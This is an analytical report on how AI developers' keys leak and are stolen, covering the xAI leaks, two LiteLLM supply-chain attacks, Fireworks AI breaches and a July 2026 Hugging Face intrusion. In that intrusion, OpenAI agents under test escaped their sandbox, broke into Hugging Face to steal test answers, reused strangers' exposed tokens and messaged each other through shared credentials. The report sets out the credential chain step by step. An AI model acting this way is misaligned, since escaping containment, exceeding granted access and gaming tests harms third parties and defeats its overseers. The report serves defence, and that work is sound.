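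GitGuardian found secrets more often in private code than in public code, with at least one in 32.2 percent of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones. Of the incidents it recorded inside companies, 28 percent came entirely from chat, ticketing and document systems. Strangers can't read internal repositories or these systems directly, but an intruder with one staff login often can, as with the secrets in Microsoft's stolen emails.

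### Blocking the upload

GitHub's push protection feature can refuse an upload that contains a recognizable key. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) announced that the feature would be on by default for all uploads to public repositories. Push protection was therefore in place a year before the first xAI leak, but it covers only certain types of key. GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (2025) lists xAI's keys as a type added in August, after both leaks.

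Two months later, GitHub added Azure's SAS tokens and one type of Hugging Face key to the secrets it blocks by default (*Secret Protection expands default pattern support*, 2025). The block might not have stopped the Microsoft leak even if it had covered SAS tokens in 2020, because users can override it if they consider a secret safe, and Microsoft's researchers meant to publish that link. GitHub doesn't raise an alert about an override unless the repository has its own protection switched on. GitGuardian (2024), which sells a competing product, says the feature can also miss secrets in large uploads and doesn't search old commits.

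An AI developer can install a check on staff computers that looks for its key format before Git records a commit, even if GitHub doesn't yet recognize that format. Such a check would probably have stopped the xAI employee if he was using a company computer, but not Elez, who worked elsewhere.

### Scanning and reports from outsiders

Scanners found both xAI keys and the Microsoft token, so the main problem came after detection. The first xAI alert went to one employee and apparently not to anyone responsible for security. At Microsoft, the finding reached the company's own system and went no further.

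Emailing the owners of leaked secrets often achieves little. In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian matched leaked private keys to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It sent more than 4,000 warnings to 600 organizations, and fewer than 10 percent responded.

Companies can at least make it easy to report a leak. Almost half of Wiz's reports failed to reach the company or got no answer, and some companies had no official channel for them. xAI had one, but when GitGuardian emailed its security team, the team sent GitGuardian to that channel when it could have acted on the email. A monitored address, with someone on duty who has authority to revoke keys, costs very little. But it only helps if a well-meaning person finds the leak first, and anybody can scan public code.

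### Revocation by the issuer

In the certificate study, most owners of the affected certificates never answered. After GitGuardian and Google contacted the certificate authorities, which issue certificates, all the affected certificates were soon invalid.

API keys can work the same way. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* lets a company register the format of its keys, and GitHub then tells the company about any that appear in public repositories. Some companies act on these reports without waiting for the customer. GitHub gives the example of Authress, a seller of login and access-control software, which automatically revokes the key and emails the account's administrator.

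The best defence against the xAI leaks would have been to cancel each key automatically when a scanner first detected it. xAI issued both keys and could have cancelled them without anyone's permission. The exposure would then probably have lasted minutes, instead of about two months in the first case.

Automatic revocation breaks any software that relies on the key. GitGuardian says companies often leave leaked secrets unrevoked for this reason, since the same key may be in several programs that nobody has listed. A provider might reasonably warn a paying customer before cutting off a busy online service, but revoking a key that opens unreleased models is worth breaking a script. Keys that training jobs depend on should be quick to replace, so that nobody hesitates to revoke them.

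### Narrow scope and expiry

Limiting what a key can open reduces the damage from a leak, even if nobody notices it. If the first xAI key had worked for only the model that the employee's program needed, a stranger could have used one model instead of 60. With a similar limit, the Hugging Face token could have opened one private model instead of about 1,000. A read-only token for only the files Microsoft meant to share would have exposed nothing private. Companies can also limit where a key works. Microsoft notes that a SAS token can be restricted to particular network addresses. A key for unreleased models rarely needs to work from outside the company's network.

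Expiry helps most with leaks that go unnoticed for a long time. If the first xAI key had expired after one day, it would have been useless for almost all of the 59 days. The same limit might have done little about Elez's key, because a scanner flagged it soon after he uploaded it and somebody else could have found it just as fast.

Microsoft recommends a lifetime of an hour or less for SAS tokens, but someone extended its own researchers' token by 30 years after it expired, presumably because the public download link had stopped working. According to Wiz, Azure keeps no record when a user creates this type of token, so the company could hardly have caught the change at the time. To cancel one of these tokens, an administrator has to replace the storage account's main key, which also disables every other token signed with it.

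Developers will keep extending expiry dates as long as they have to renew keys by hand. If a program instead proves its identity each time it runs and receives a short-lived credential, there is no lasting key for anyone to paste into a file.

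## Keys stolen from build systems: the LiteLLM compromise of 2026

A key has to be available on the machine that uses it, so malicious software on that machine can copy it even if the key never appears in public code. In March 2026, criminals tampered with a security scanner and used it to steal the publishing keys for LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets developers send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. They then used the LiteLLM package to collect keys from people who installed it.

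### What build pipelines do and why they hold keys

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that turns code into finished software. When a developer uploads a change, computers called runners fetch the code, install any other software it needs and test the result. If the change is part of a release, another job publishes the finished program. Python programs usually go to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry that lets anyone install them with one command.

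Publishing requires a credential for the registry. Other jobs need credentials for tasks such as reading private code or starting test servers in the cloud. An AI developer's pipeline may also have keys to the storage that holds the developer's checkpoints.

A pipeline is a risky place for keys because it runs so much code that the company didn't write. AI developers rely on shared packages for handling data, training models and connecting to model providers. These packages depend on other packages, so a team that picks ten may install hundreds. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month, and many of its users got it only as part of something else, such as a framework for building AI agents.

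### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free scanner that searches software for known security flaws. Many companies run it automatically in pipelines that also hold their keys. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers first got into Trivy's release systems in late February 2026 by exploiting a configuration mistake, and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked.

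Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), a record of the vulnerability, adds that replacing the credentials took a few days. During that time, an attacker with a working token could have read the new secrets. Revoking all the old credentials before creating new ones is safer, even if this stops releases for a while.

On 19 March, the attackers used stolen credentials to publish a tampered version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made pipeline step that runs the scanner on GitHub. A version tag is a label that points to a commit, and anyone with enough access to the repository can make it point to a different one. Pipelines that had used the same tag for months or years therefore started running the attackers' code. This code stole secrets before running the genuine scan, so users saw the results they expected.

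The Trivy team noticed the attack about three hours after it began, but some of the tampered software stayed available until the next morning. On 22 March the attackers got back in and published two more tampered versions on Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software images.

LiteLLM used the scanner Trivy to check its own code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer describe three weaknesses that gave the scanner access to the company's publishing keys (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

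- All of the pipeline's jobs shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials meant for publishing.
- The publishing keys were permanent and stored in environment variables, which are settings that programs in the same environment can usually read.
- The pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to install.

This is the most likely explanation, but nobody has published proof of it. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* says the exact machine and route are unconfirmed. The date of the theft is also uncertain. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts it on 24 March, but the known tampered versions of Trivy were no longer available by then, so an earlier date seems more likely. If the attackers took LiteLLM's PyPI token on 19 March, the token still worked five days later.

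### Two malicious releases

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, to PyPI. They uploaded a second, 1.82.8, 13 minutes later. The stolen token let them do this without going through LiteLLM's release process or changing its public code on GitHub, so a developer who reviewed that code would have found nothing wrong.

Both versions searched the computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. The second was worse because its malicious code ran every time Python started, even in programs that did not use LiteLLM.

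A bug in the malware exposed the attack. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) reports that the malware's second version started more and more copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, a research company. Someone who controlled a maintainer's account then closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned". FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion with spam.

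LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the project's own incident report, says the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Integrity360 says the block came at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. It also says FutureSearch made its discovery at 11:48, after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. At least one of these accounts must be wrong. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the package up to 16:00 UTC to check their systems.

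People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it specified exact versions of the packages it needed.

### What the stolen archive shows

In August 2026, the security company Hudson Rock published an analysis of the stolen data. The company had obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files, but has not said how. It linked 118,829 dumps from build runners to 2,488 corporate domains. Each dump is a copy of the settings and secrets that the malware found on one occasion.

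LiteLLM has 95 million downloads a month, so it would normally have about 88,000 in 40 minutes. Hudson Rock could link more dumps than that to companies. A single installation could produce several dumps because the second malicious version ran whenever Python started, so the number of dumps is not the number of infected machines. The malicious versions may also have been available for longer than LiteLLM says.

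A domain doesn't always represent a separate company either. In one dump, a developer's email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, while the server names belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz, according to GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM hack* (2026). Many other dumps contain working passwords and keys but nothing that identifies the owners, so nobody can warn them.

The organizations on the list had secrets exposed, but attackers did not necessarily break into their systems. CloudSEK, another security company, counted close to 2,500 organizations in a similar set of files and stressed that it was counting exposure, not confirmed breaches. Showing a breach would require evidence that someone had used a company's keys. At least one victim, the AI startup Mercor, has publicly confirmed that the attack affected it. None of these accounts reports stolen model weights, although cloud keys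 like those in the archive can give access to storage where companies keep weights.

Many of the keys may still have been usable in August. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who contacted a large American technology company about its exposed credentials. The company told him it had replaced them all. He tested them, as its disclosure policy allowed, and "almost every one worked". This is only one company, but the result fits GitGuardian's finding that most secrets in public code still worked years after they leaked.

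### Replacing the permanent key

A pipeline doesn't need to store a permanent publishing key. PyPI offers an alternative called Trusted Publishing, which LiteLLM started to adopt after the March attack. The maintainer first tells PyPI which repository and which workflow may publish the package. A workflow is the file that lists a pipeline's jobs. Each release then goes as follows:

1. The publishing job asks the build platform, such as GitHub, for an identity statement.
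2. The platform writes a short statement that names the repository and workflow, the service it is meant for and an expiry time. It signs the statement with its private key.
3. The job sends the statement to PyPI.
4. PyPI checks the signature with the platform's public key. It also checks that the statement is meant for PyPI, has not expired and names the repository and workflow that the maintainer registered.
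5. If everything matches, PyPI issues a credential that can upload only this package and expires after 15 minutes.
6. The job uploads the release.

The big cloud providers accept identity statements in much the same way. For example, an AI developer can let one workflow write to one storage folder without giving the pipeline a permanent cloud key. The rule must be narrow, because if the cloud accepts statements from every workflow in the company, malicious code in any test job can request access to the same folder.

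A stolen permanent token works until somebody revokes it. If the keys that Beaumont tried in mid-August were stolen on 24 March, they had worked for more than 140 days. A 15-minute credential stolen at a random moment works for another seven and a half minutes on average, and never for more than 15. Attackers also have less opportunity to steal one. If a project publishes once a day, a valid credential exists for only about 1 percent of the time, whereas a permanent token can be stolen at any time.

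If LiteLLM had used Trusted Publishing and run the scanner in a separate job from publishing, the tampered scanner would have found no PyPI token in the pipeline. The attackers would have had to get into the publishing job, which is harder and more likely to leave traces in LiteLLM's logs.

### What 15 minutes still allows

Malicious code inside the publishing job can use the credential before it expires, or request a new one. The attackers uploaded both malicious versions of LiteLLM within 13 minutes, so a single credential lasting 15 minutes could have been enough. Companies therefore need other defences to keep malicious code out of the job.

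One safeguard is to run tests, scans and publishing on separate machines, and to let only the publishing job request an identity statement. Dholakia and Jaff planned this for LiteLLM's new pipeline. The publishing job should do as little as possible, ideally only uploading a finished package. Separation protects the credential, but malicious code in an earlier job could still alter the package before it reaches the publishing job.

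Developers can reduce that risk by pinning each dependency to an exact version, preferably with a hash of its contents. Aqua Security recommends that pipelines refer to the full hash of a commit instead of a version tag, because an attacker who changes the tag can't change what the hash refers to. Pinning to a tag such as "0.34.0" would not have helped in March.

Pinned software still needs updates, and a developer could pin a malicious version by mistake. Dholakia and Jaff therefore proposed a waiting period before adopting new versions. Volunteers and security companies usually find malicious releases of popular packages quickly, and a delay of even a few days would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions. The delay also holds back security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions for urgent ones.

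The last defence is for a person to approve each release. For important software, a company can require multiparty authorization, which means a second person must approve a sensitive action. Attackers got past such a rule at LiteLLM in October.

### The second LiteLLM attack, in October

After March, LiteLLM improved its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new defences, including Trusted Publishing, signed software images and a rule that only an account tied to a particular office laptop could publish. But on 21 October 2026, in LiteLLM's words, "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

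LiteLLM's first explanation, which involved a recently patched flaw and tokens in log files, was partly wrong. Two days later it published a full analysis, which GitGuardian summarizes. On 27 May, someone had accidentally put a file containing an administrative key for an internal service in a public repository. The team deleted the file about three hours later but did not revoke the key. The same mistake left xAI's first leaked key working for two months, but in LiteLLM's case an attacker is known to have used the key.

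On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to enter the internal service and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's organization. Nobody had limited what the token could do, so it gave access to every repository. The attacker used it to run workflows that stole tokens from two more engineers.

According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule earlier that week, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. IT-Administrator says the change was temporary and meant to speed up bug fixes for customers. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. They inserted malicious code by making the pipeline take its source from "Berri-AI/litellm", a repository whose name differs from the genuine "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen.

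Trusted Publishing couldn't stop this because PyPI checks which repository and workflow a publishing request comes from, and the request came from LiteLLM's genuine pipeline. PyPI has no way to detect tampering with the pipeline's instructions. Signatures had the same weakness, since the pipeline signed whatever it built. In November, LiteLLM stopped using a stored key for signing, which leaves one fewer secret to steal but would probably not have prevented the October attack.

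The approval rule failed because it checked for two tokens, and one person can hold two tokens. If each approval had required a touch on a security key, copied tokens would not have been enough. The earlier rule about the office laptop came closer to this. An AI developer that requires two people to approve access to weights should require both to approve with a device. Otherwise, an attacker may only have to steal a second token.

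Revoking the key in May would have been simpler and would have prevented the whole attack, since the attacker used that key to enter the internal service. Least privilege would also have helped, because a token that could only suggest changes to one repository would not have let the attacker take over the release process.

### How quickly thieves collect and use keys

The malicious version from October stayed on PyPI for less than two hours. The Vanguard USA cites a Wiz estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen cloud keys to see which AI models the keys could reach. Credentials that expired after 15 minutes or an hour would have been useless by then, but an attacker this fast leaves people very little time to replace permanent keys by hand.

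A campaign in November shows how quickly one attacker can collect keys without tampering with a package. Fadilpašić (2026) reported it on 1 December in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*. CloudSEK, which investigated the campaign and named it React2Keys, dates it to 9–19 November, so the attacker stole about 5,000 logins a day.

Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* (2026) describes how the attacker exploited a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, for which a fix had been available since December 2025. The attacker's software checked public records of new website certificates every three minutes to find possible targets. After breaking in, the attacker took the keys the servers used to connect to databases, clouds and AI services, and tested which AI keys still worked. The attacker also used stolen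 cloud accounts to search for more vulnerable servers, so the victims paid for part of the campaign.

The 19,000 servers far exceed the minimum of 766 that Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* counted in an earlier campaign using the same flaw. The comparison is weak evidence of how much AI contributed, because Cisco Talos counted the victims while that campaign was still going on. CloudSEK's figures also don't show how many of the keys were valuable. CloudSEK identified just over 400 affected organizations, far fewer than the number of servers.

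Installing the React fix in time would have prevented these thefts. After a theft, a company also had to replace the stolen keys and remove the key the attacker had added to its servers to get back in. Short-lived credentials alone would not have been enough, because an intruder who still had access to a server could take the new ones it received.

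## Keys inside running clusters: the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

Programs in a running cluster need constant access to their keys, unlike a build job, which needs them for a few minutes at a time. In July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They got in through a malicious dataset, then used the keys they found in one cluster to reach others.

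### How the parts of a cluster authenticate

Clusters that process data or train models run on much the same software, often Kubernetes. Each program runs in a container, which packages it with the files it needs and separates it from other programs on the same machine. A control service decides which machine runs which container. Many companies rent the machines from a cloud provider, so they also have a cloud account with its own identities and permissions.

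These parts authenticate to each other in several ways:

- A container sends the control service a token that names its service account, which is the machine identity it runs under.
- A machine gets temporary cloud credentials from the cloud's metadata service. This service answers only requests that come from the machine itself, so it doesn't ask for a password.
- The machine also has to identify itself to the control service, and in some clouds it does this with its cloud credentials.
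- Containers log in to databases and other services with passwords or keys that the company gives them.

Default settings often leave these layers poorly separated. Everywan points out that Kubernetes puts a service-account token in every container, even if the program never contacts the control service, unless an administrator turns this off. Code in a container can often also get the machine's cloud credentials from the metadata service, because its requests come from the machine it runs on. Those credentials usually give access to much more than the container's own.

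### Why code in a container can read its keys

A program that logs in to a database with a password must be able to read that password. Companies often supply such passwords and keys through environment variables. They may encrypt the password in storage and restrict which employees can see it, but the program's container still gets a readable copy when it starts. Any code that then runs in the container under the same user account can read that copy, including code that an attacker has injected.

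The attacker may not need to run code to get the keys. The operating system makes environment variables available as a file, so a flaw that lets an attacker read local files can reveal the keys. Reading them normally leaves no trace in the logs. Storing the keys in an ordinary file makes little difference, since the program needs permission to read that file too.

A key is therefore hard to hide from an intruder inside the container, and it is more useful to limit what the key gives access to. Microsoft notes that one compromised container serving an AI model can expose tokens for other programs in the cluster, as well as credentials for build systems and model repositories. The container must also load the model's weights, so an intruder who takes it over can probably copy them.

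### From an uploaded dataset to administrator rights

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had switched off the safeguards that limit such behaviour in its products. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. They ran as agents, programs in which a model chooses its own steps towards a goal. They escaped their isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and tried to steal those answers.

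According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' first useful credentials belonged to 14 Hugging Face users and were in a public dataset, where an agent found them on 10 July. The agent confirmed that the accounts could upload, then shared the credentials with other agents. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face opens such files. This made a worker, one of the containers that process datasets, return some of its local files, including its environment variables. These files gave the agents cloud keys and a permanent database password before they had run any code on Hugging Face's machines. A second flaw in the same process let them run code on the worker.

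Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is a technical timeline of what happened next. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) and Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) go through that timeline step by step. The table, based on the latter two, tracks the credentials through 11 July.

| Time (UTC) | Credential the agents used | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
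| 10:10 | The worker's service-account token | The cluster's control service |
| 17:33 | The machine's temporary cloud credentials | Lists of the company's networks, clusters and software registries |
| 19:53 | New service-account tokens for a storage component | Full control of machines in the cluster |
| 19:59 | The database password from the worker's environment | Read access to an internal database |
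| 20:23 | Full control of a machine, plus the new tokens | A stored secret that contained 136 keys |
| 21:23 | A key for the company's VPN, from those 136 | The company's private network |
| 22:43 | A connector credential, also from the 136 | Administrator rights on other clusters |

The whole sequence took about twelve and a half hours. This fits the figure of under 13 hours that OpenAI gave in an August talk, as reported by Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

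The agents got new tokens for the storage component by asking the cluster for them. They had used the machine's cloud credentials to authenticate to the control service as that machine, which had permission to request the tokens. The storage component had permission to create containers anywhere in the cluster. Hugging Face had no rule against containers that take full control of the machine they run on, so the agents created some.

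Hugging Face says everything afterwards "descends from" the secret with the 136 keys. The agents used the VPN key to enrol 181 devices in the private network during the attack. The connector credential led to even more damage. The connector was an internal service that gave access to many clusters, and Hugging Face had set it up with full administrator rights and one credential for all the clusters. According to Delinea, the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second, and reached most of the others that accepted the same credential.

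OpenAI gives a narrower account, reporting administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a container with extensive rights in another. The companies also differ on the first cluster, where Intelliway counts 11 machines under the agents' full control and OpenAI says "at least one". Both reconstructed events from incomplete logs and may have counted different things.

The agents also took a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. Losing a signing key is worse than losing a token, because anyone with the key can issue new tokens that pass every check. Hugging Face saw the agents use such tokens only to read their own private datasets, and it has since replaced the key.

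Delinea, which sells identity security, is right that multifactor authentication for staff would have made no difference, because nobody logged in as a member of staff. It also argues that the agents never had to defeat an authentication control, and says ten of the attack's twelve steps were "reads". But in its own step-by-step account it labels only four steps that way, and the others include the upload, the code execution and several logins with stolen keys. The attack also needed two software flaws to begin.

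### What the agents reached and what they left alone

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions from between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The attack lasted four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions on the busiest day, Saturday 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed.

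The agents reached no customer content except five datasets with solutions to the test. They also saw operational data. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the stolen credentials included some for an internal messaging service.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps, and found its published packages and container images clean. The database's audit log shows no changes by the agents. They had gained write access to internal code, but none of their changes reached users. Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test* credits a policy on what the build system may run, which blocked a malicious build script.

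The loss was small partly because of how the agents behaved. They sent every destructive cloud command in dry-run mode, which simulates a command without carrying it out, and they were looking only for the answers to a test. An intruder with the same access who was interested in weights would presumably have searched for the private models that Hugging Face stores for many companies. The small loss is therefore weak evidence that Hugging Face's defences would have protected those models.

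### Exposed credentials at other services

OpenAI said in an update on 28 July that its models had also used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts at four other services. The models relayed traffic and prepared parts of the attack through one account and stored data in another. They only read data in the remaining two, which were not used in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had seen no evidence of wider harm to these services or their other customers, but said that models had accessed "a few accounts" in other tests.

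OpenAI's technical report gives an earlier example from a training run in May, in which nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. The agent needed a file that OpenAI had left out of its task by mistake. It guessed that the file came from Hugging Face and searched there with a stranger's exposed token.

The owners of all these accounts had the same problem as xAI with its leaked keys. A leaked key may once have gone unnoticed because nobody bothered to look for it, but an agent stuck on a task may search old public posts for hours. This makes it more urgent for services to cancel exposed keys automatically.

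### Revoking the keys and rebuilding the machines

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also rebuilt the compromised machines, so that the agents couldn't simply read the new keys. The company advised its users to replace their access tokens too.

Hugging Face had revoked the stolen credentials by 20 July, when OpenAI asked for help cancelling some it had found in its own investigation. According to Willison, this was how OpenAI realized that its models were behind the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

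To know which keys to replace, Hugging Face had to search more than 17,000 logged events for every credential the agents had touched. It used language models for this and says the work took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Attack logs are full of keys that may still work, and sending them to an outside AI service creates another copy, a risk other companies could easily overlook.

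### Which step each defence would have affected

Isolating the processing of untrusted data would have helped most. Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, so the workers that open these files could open a malicious one at any time. If the workers had run in a separate cluster and cloud account, with no valuable keys and no network route to the company's other systems, the agents would have gained little by taking one over. Hugging Face filtered the addresses a worker could fetch data from, and this blocked an early attempt to reach the metadata service. The filter didn't cover local files, which the agents tried next.

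Hugging Face now blocks all containers from reaching the metadata service. Delinea calls this the most effective single change, since it would have denied the agents the machine's cloud credentials, which they needed to pose as the machine. It also requires only a change of settings. It might only have delayed these agents, though, because they would still have had the worker's own token and plenty of time to look for another route.

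One identity per workload means giving each program its own service account with only the rights it needs. In July, the agents did little harm with the worker's account, but the storage component's right to create containers anywhere gave them full control of machines. Narrower rights for that component, or a rule against containers that can take over the machine they run on, would probably have blocked that step. Hugging Face has since tightened its rules on which containers may run.

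The agents' last step depended on a shared administrator key. If each cluster had used its own connector credential, one stolen copy would have opened only one cluster, and the logs would have shown which. Splitting up the 136 keys would also have helped. A program that needs one key should have permission to read only that one. An intruder with full control of a machine can still take every program's keys, so the most valuable keys should be kept on separate machines.

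Short-lived credentials would have helped in some cases more than others. The storage component's tokens expired after 24 hours, almost twice as long as the whole sequence on 11 July. Even a one-hour limit would have left time for about 320 actions at that day's average rate, and an intruder inside the cluster can often get a new token when the old one expires. Expiry would have been more useful for the 14 leaked user credentials and the permanent database password. For the VPN key, a limit on uses mattered more than expiry, because a single-use key could have enrolled only one device instead of 181.

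Restricting where a credential works would have closed part of this gap. At 17:33 the agents used the machine's temporary cloud credentials from addresses outside Hugging Face. If those credentials had worked only from the company's own network, the requests would have failed, however recently the credentials had been issued. The agents could have sent the requests through the compromised worker instead, but that would have been slower and easier to trace.

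Alerts could have shortened the attack. Some of the warning signs were distinctive, such as a machine's credentials being used outside the company or dozens of new devices appearing on the private network. Hugging Face's monitoring software, which also uses language models, correctly connected the signs of an intrusion on a weekend, but according to Anzenna it never paged anyone. Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

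Other misuse is harder to spot. Microsoft warns that when an intruder uses a container's cloud credentials, the request looks routine in the logs. It also reports that 51 percent of the workload identities it observed in production were completely inactive. Deleting these is an easy way to improve security. If a company isn't sure an old identity is safe to delete, it can at least set an alert for any use of it.

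### Whether an AI intruder calls for a different defence

Security organizations disagree about how much has changed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the remedies are still least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) says basic security hygiene alone can't stop autonomous agents.

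The steps support SANS's view. A skilled person could have used every credential in the table, and each of the defences above would work against a person too. But speed and patience matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose an attack needs ten steps, and an attacker has an 80 percent chance of getting through each on the first try. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. With two independent tries at each step it rises to 66 percent, and with three to 92 percent. These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent, but they show why it matters that the agents could fail thousands of times and keep going.

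Fortune reports that Hugging Face likewise said agents greatly increase the number of paths an attacker can test. Companies have often tolerated a few small weaknesses because combining them into an attack takes a lot of tedious work. That is riskier now that agents can do much of this work, so companies have more reason to put off fewer familiar repairs and to rely less on defences that only slow an intruder down.

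### Giving an AI agent its own identity

Companies also run their own agents and need to decide what those agents can open. An agent that uses the keys of the engineer who starts it can open everything she can. Suppose she asks it to find out why a training job crashed. The agent needs to read one log file, but her account can also read checkpoints and start jobs. She would not copy the weights to get around an error message, but an agent might try anything her keys allow, as the agent in May did with a stranger's token.

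When an agent inherits an engineer's keys, investigators can't tell from the logs which of them took an action, as with any shared login. Revoking the keys to stop the agent would also lock the engineer out.

It is better to give each agent its own machine identity, which has rights for one task and expires when the task ends. The logs can then record both the agent and the person who started it. A separate program can hold the agent's keys, check each request and add the key before passing the request on, so the agent doesn't have to see the keys. The agent could still misuse its access during the task, but it couldn't hand the key to other agents, as OpenAI's agents repeatedly did.

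The Cloud Security Alliance recommends treating every agent as a "bounded, privileged insider identity", which means limiting and watching it as a company would an employee with sensitive access. SANS advises monitoring for machine identities that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human".

In OpenAI's own research systems, many workloads shared one credential by design for the software that supplied packages, instead of having separate identities. The agents used it to leave each other messages, which required no software flaw. In late June, some of them exploited a flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator access to that software. OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July and stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads. On 8 July the agents found another way to exchange messages, through an interface that, according to Willison, required no authentication,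 so separate identities alone would not have helped there.

Later in July the agents went further into OpenAI's research systems. According to Willison's account of the company's talk, they exploited much the same weaknesses as at Hugging Face. They took cloud credentials from the metadata service, found service accounts with too many permissions and became administrators of a cluster. OpenAI says the activity did not affect its customer data or how its products worked. For other AI developers, this breach is perhaps more worrying than the one at Hugging Face, because an administrator of a training cluster can usually read its checkpoints.

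Training models to behave better should reduce the risk. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the settings and instructions of the public ChatGPT. A company that runs agents millions of times would still see failures, and the damage each one can do depends on the agent's keys. OpenAI also plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. At the pace of 11 July, agents could take 160 actions in that time.

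### Two break-ins at Fireworks AI

A developer can also lose control of its machines through the company that hosts them. Fireworks AI, which provides AI infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers, discovered a break-in on 6 October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a well-known criminal group stole account and billing information, along with secrets that give people or programs access to systems. Fireworks said the incident affected a "limited number of customer accounts".

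On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they reached those machines through the provider and ran their own program. In this second incident they accessed internal data, invoices, datasets and what the report calls other AI-related data. That phrase could cover customers' fine-tuned models, but nobody has reported a theft of weights. It is also unclear whether the secrets stolen in the first break-in were connected to the second.

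Strong logins for Fireworks' own staff would not have kept out someone who got in through the provider. Anyone who rents machines has to trust the provider's administrators to some extent, and so also the security of their accounts. A developer can limit the damage by keeping customer data and long-lived keys off development machines, and by giving those machines identities that can't access production.

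One affected customer was Notion, which makes workplace software and used Fireworks to run open-weight models. Fireworks first notified it on 2 November, nine days after the intruders reached the development machines. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have accessed data belonging to Notion's customers. A customer in this position should also revoke every key it has given the supplier, without waiting to hear whether anyone stole it.

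Fireworks described its breaches as part of a wider series of attacks in which criminals take over companies' access to language models and often resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day at some victims, and up to $1 million in total before the victim cut off access. Because these thieves want to run models at someone else's expense, a spending limit on each key would cap the loss before anyone noticed the theft.

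## Valid accounts in the wrong hands: unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

In the earlier break-ins, intruders used other people's credentials. In April 2026, a small group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closely restricted AI model, through an account that one member held legitimately. Anthropic, which developed the model, considered it powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks.

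### What Bloomberg reported and what Anthropic confirmed

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave just over 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since.

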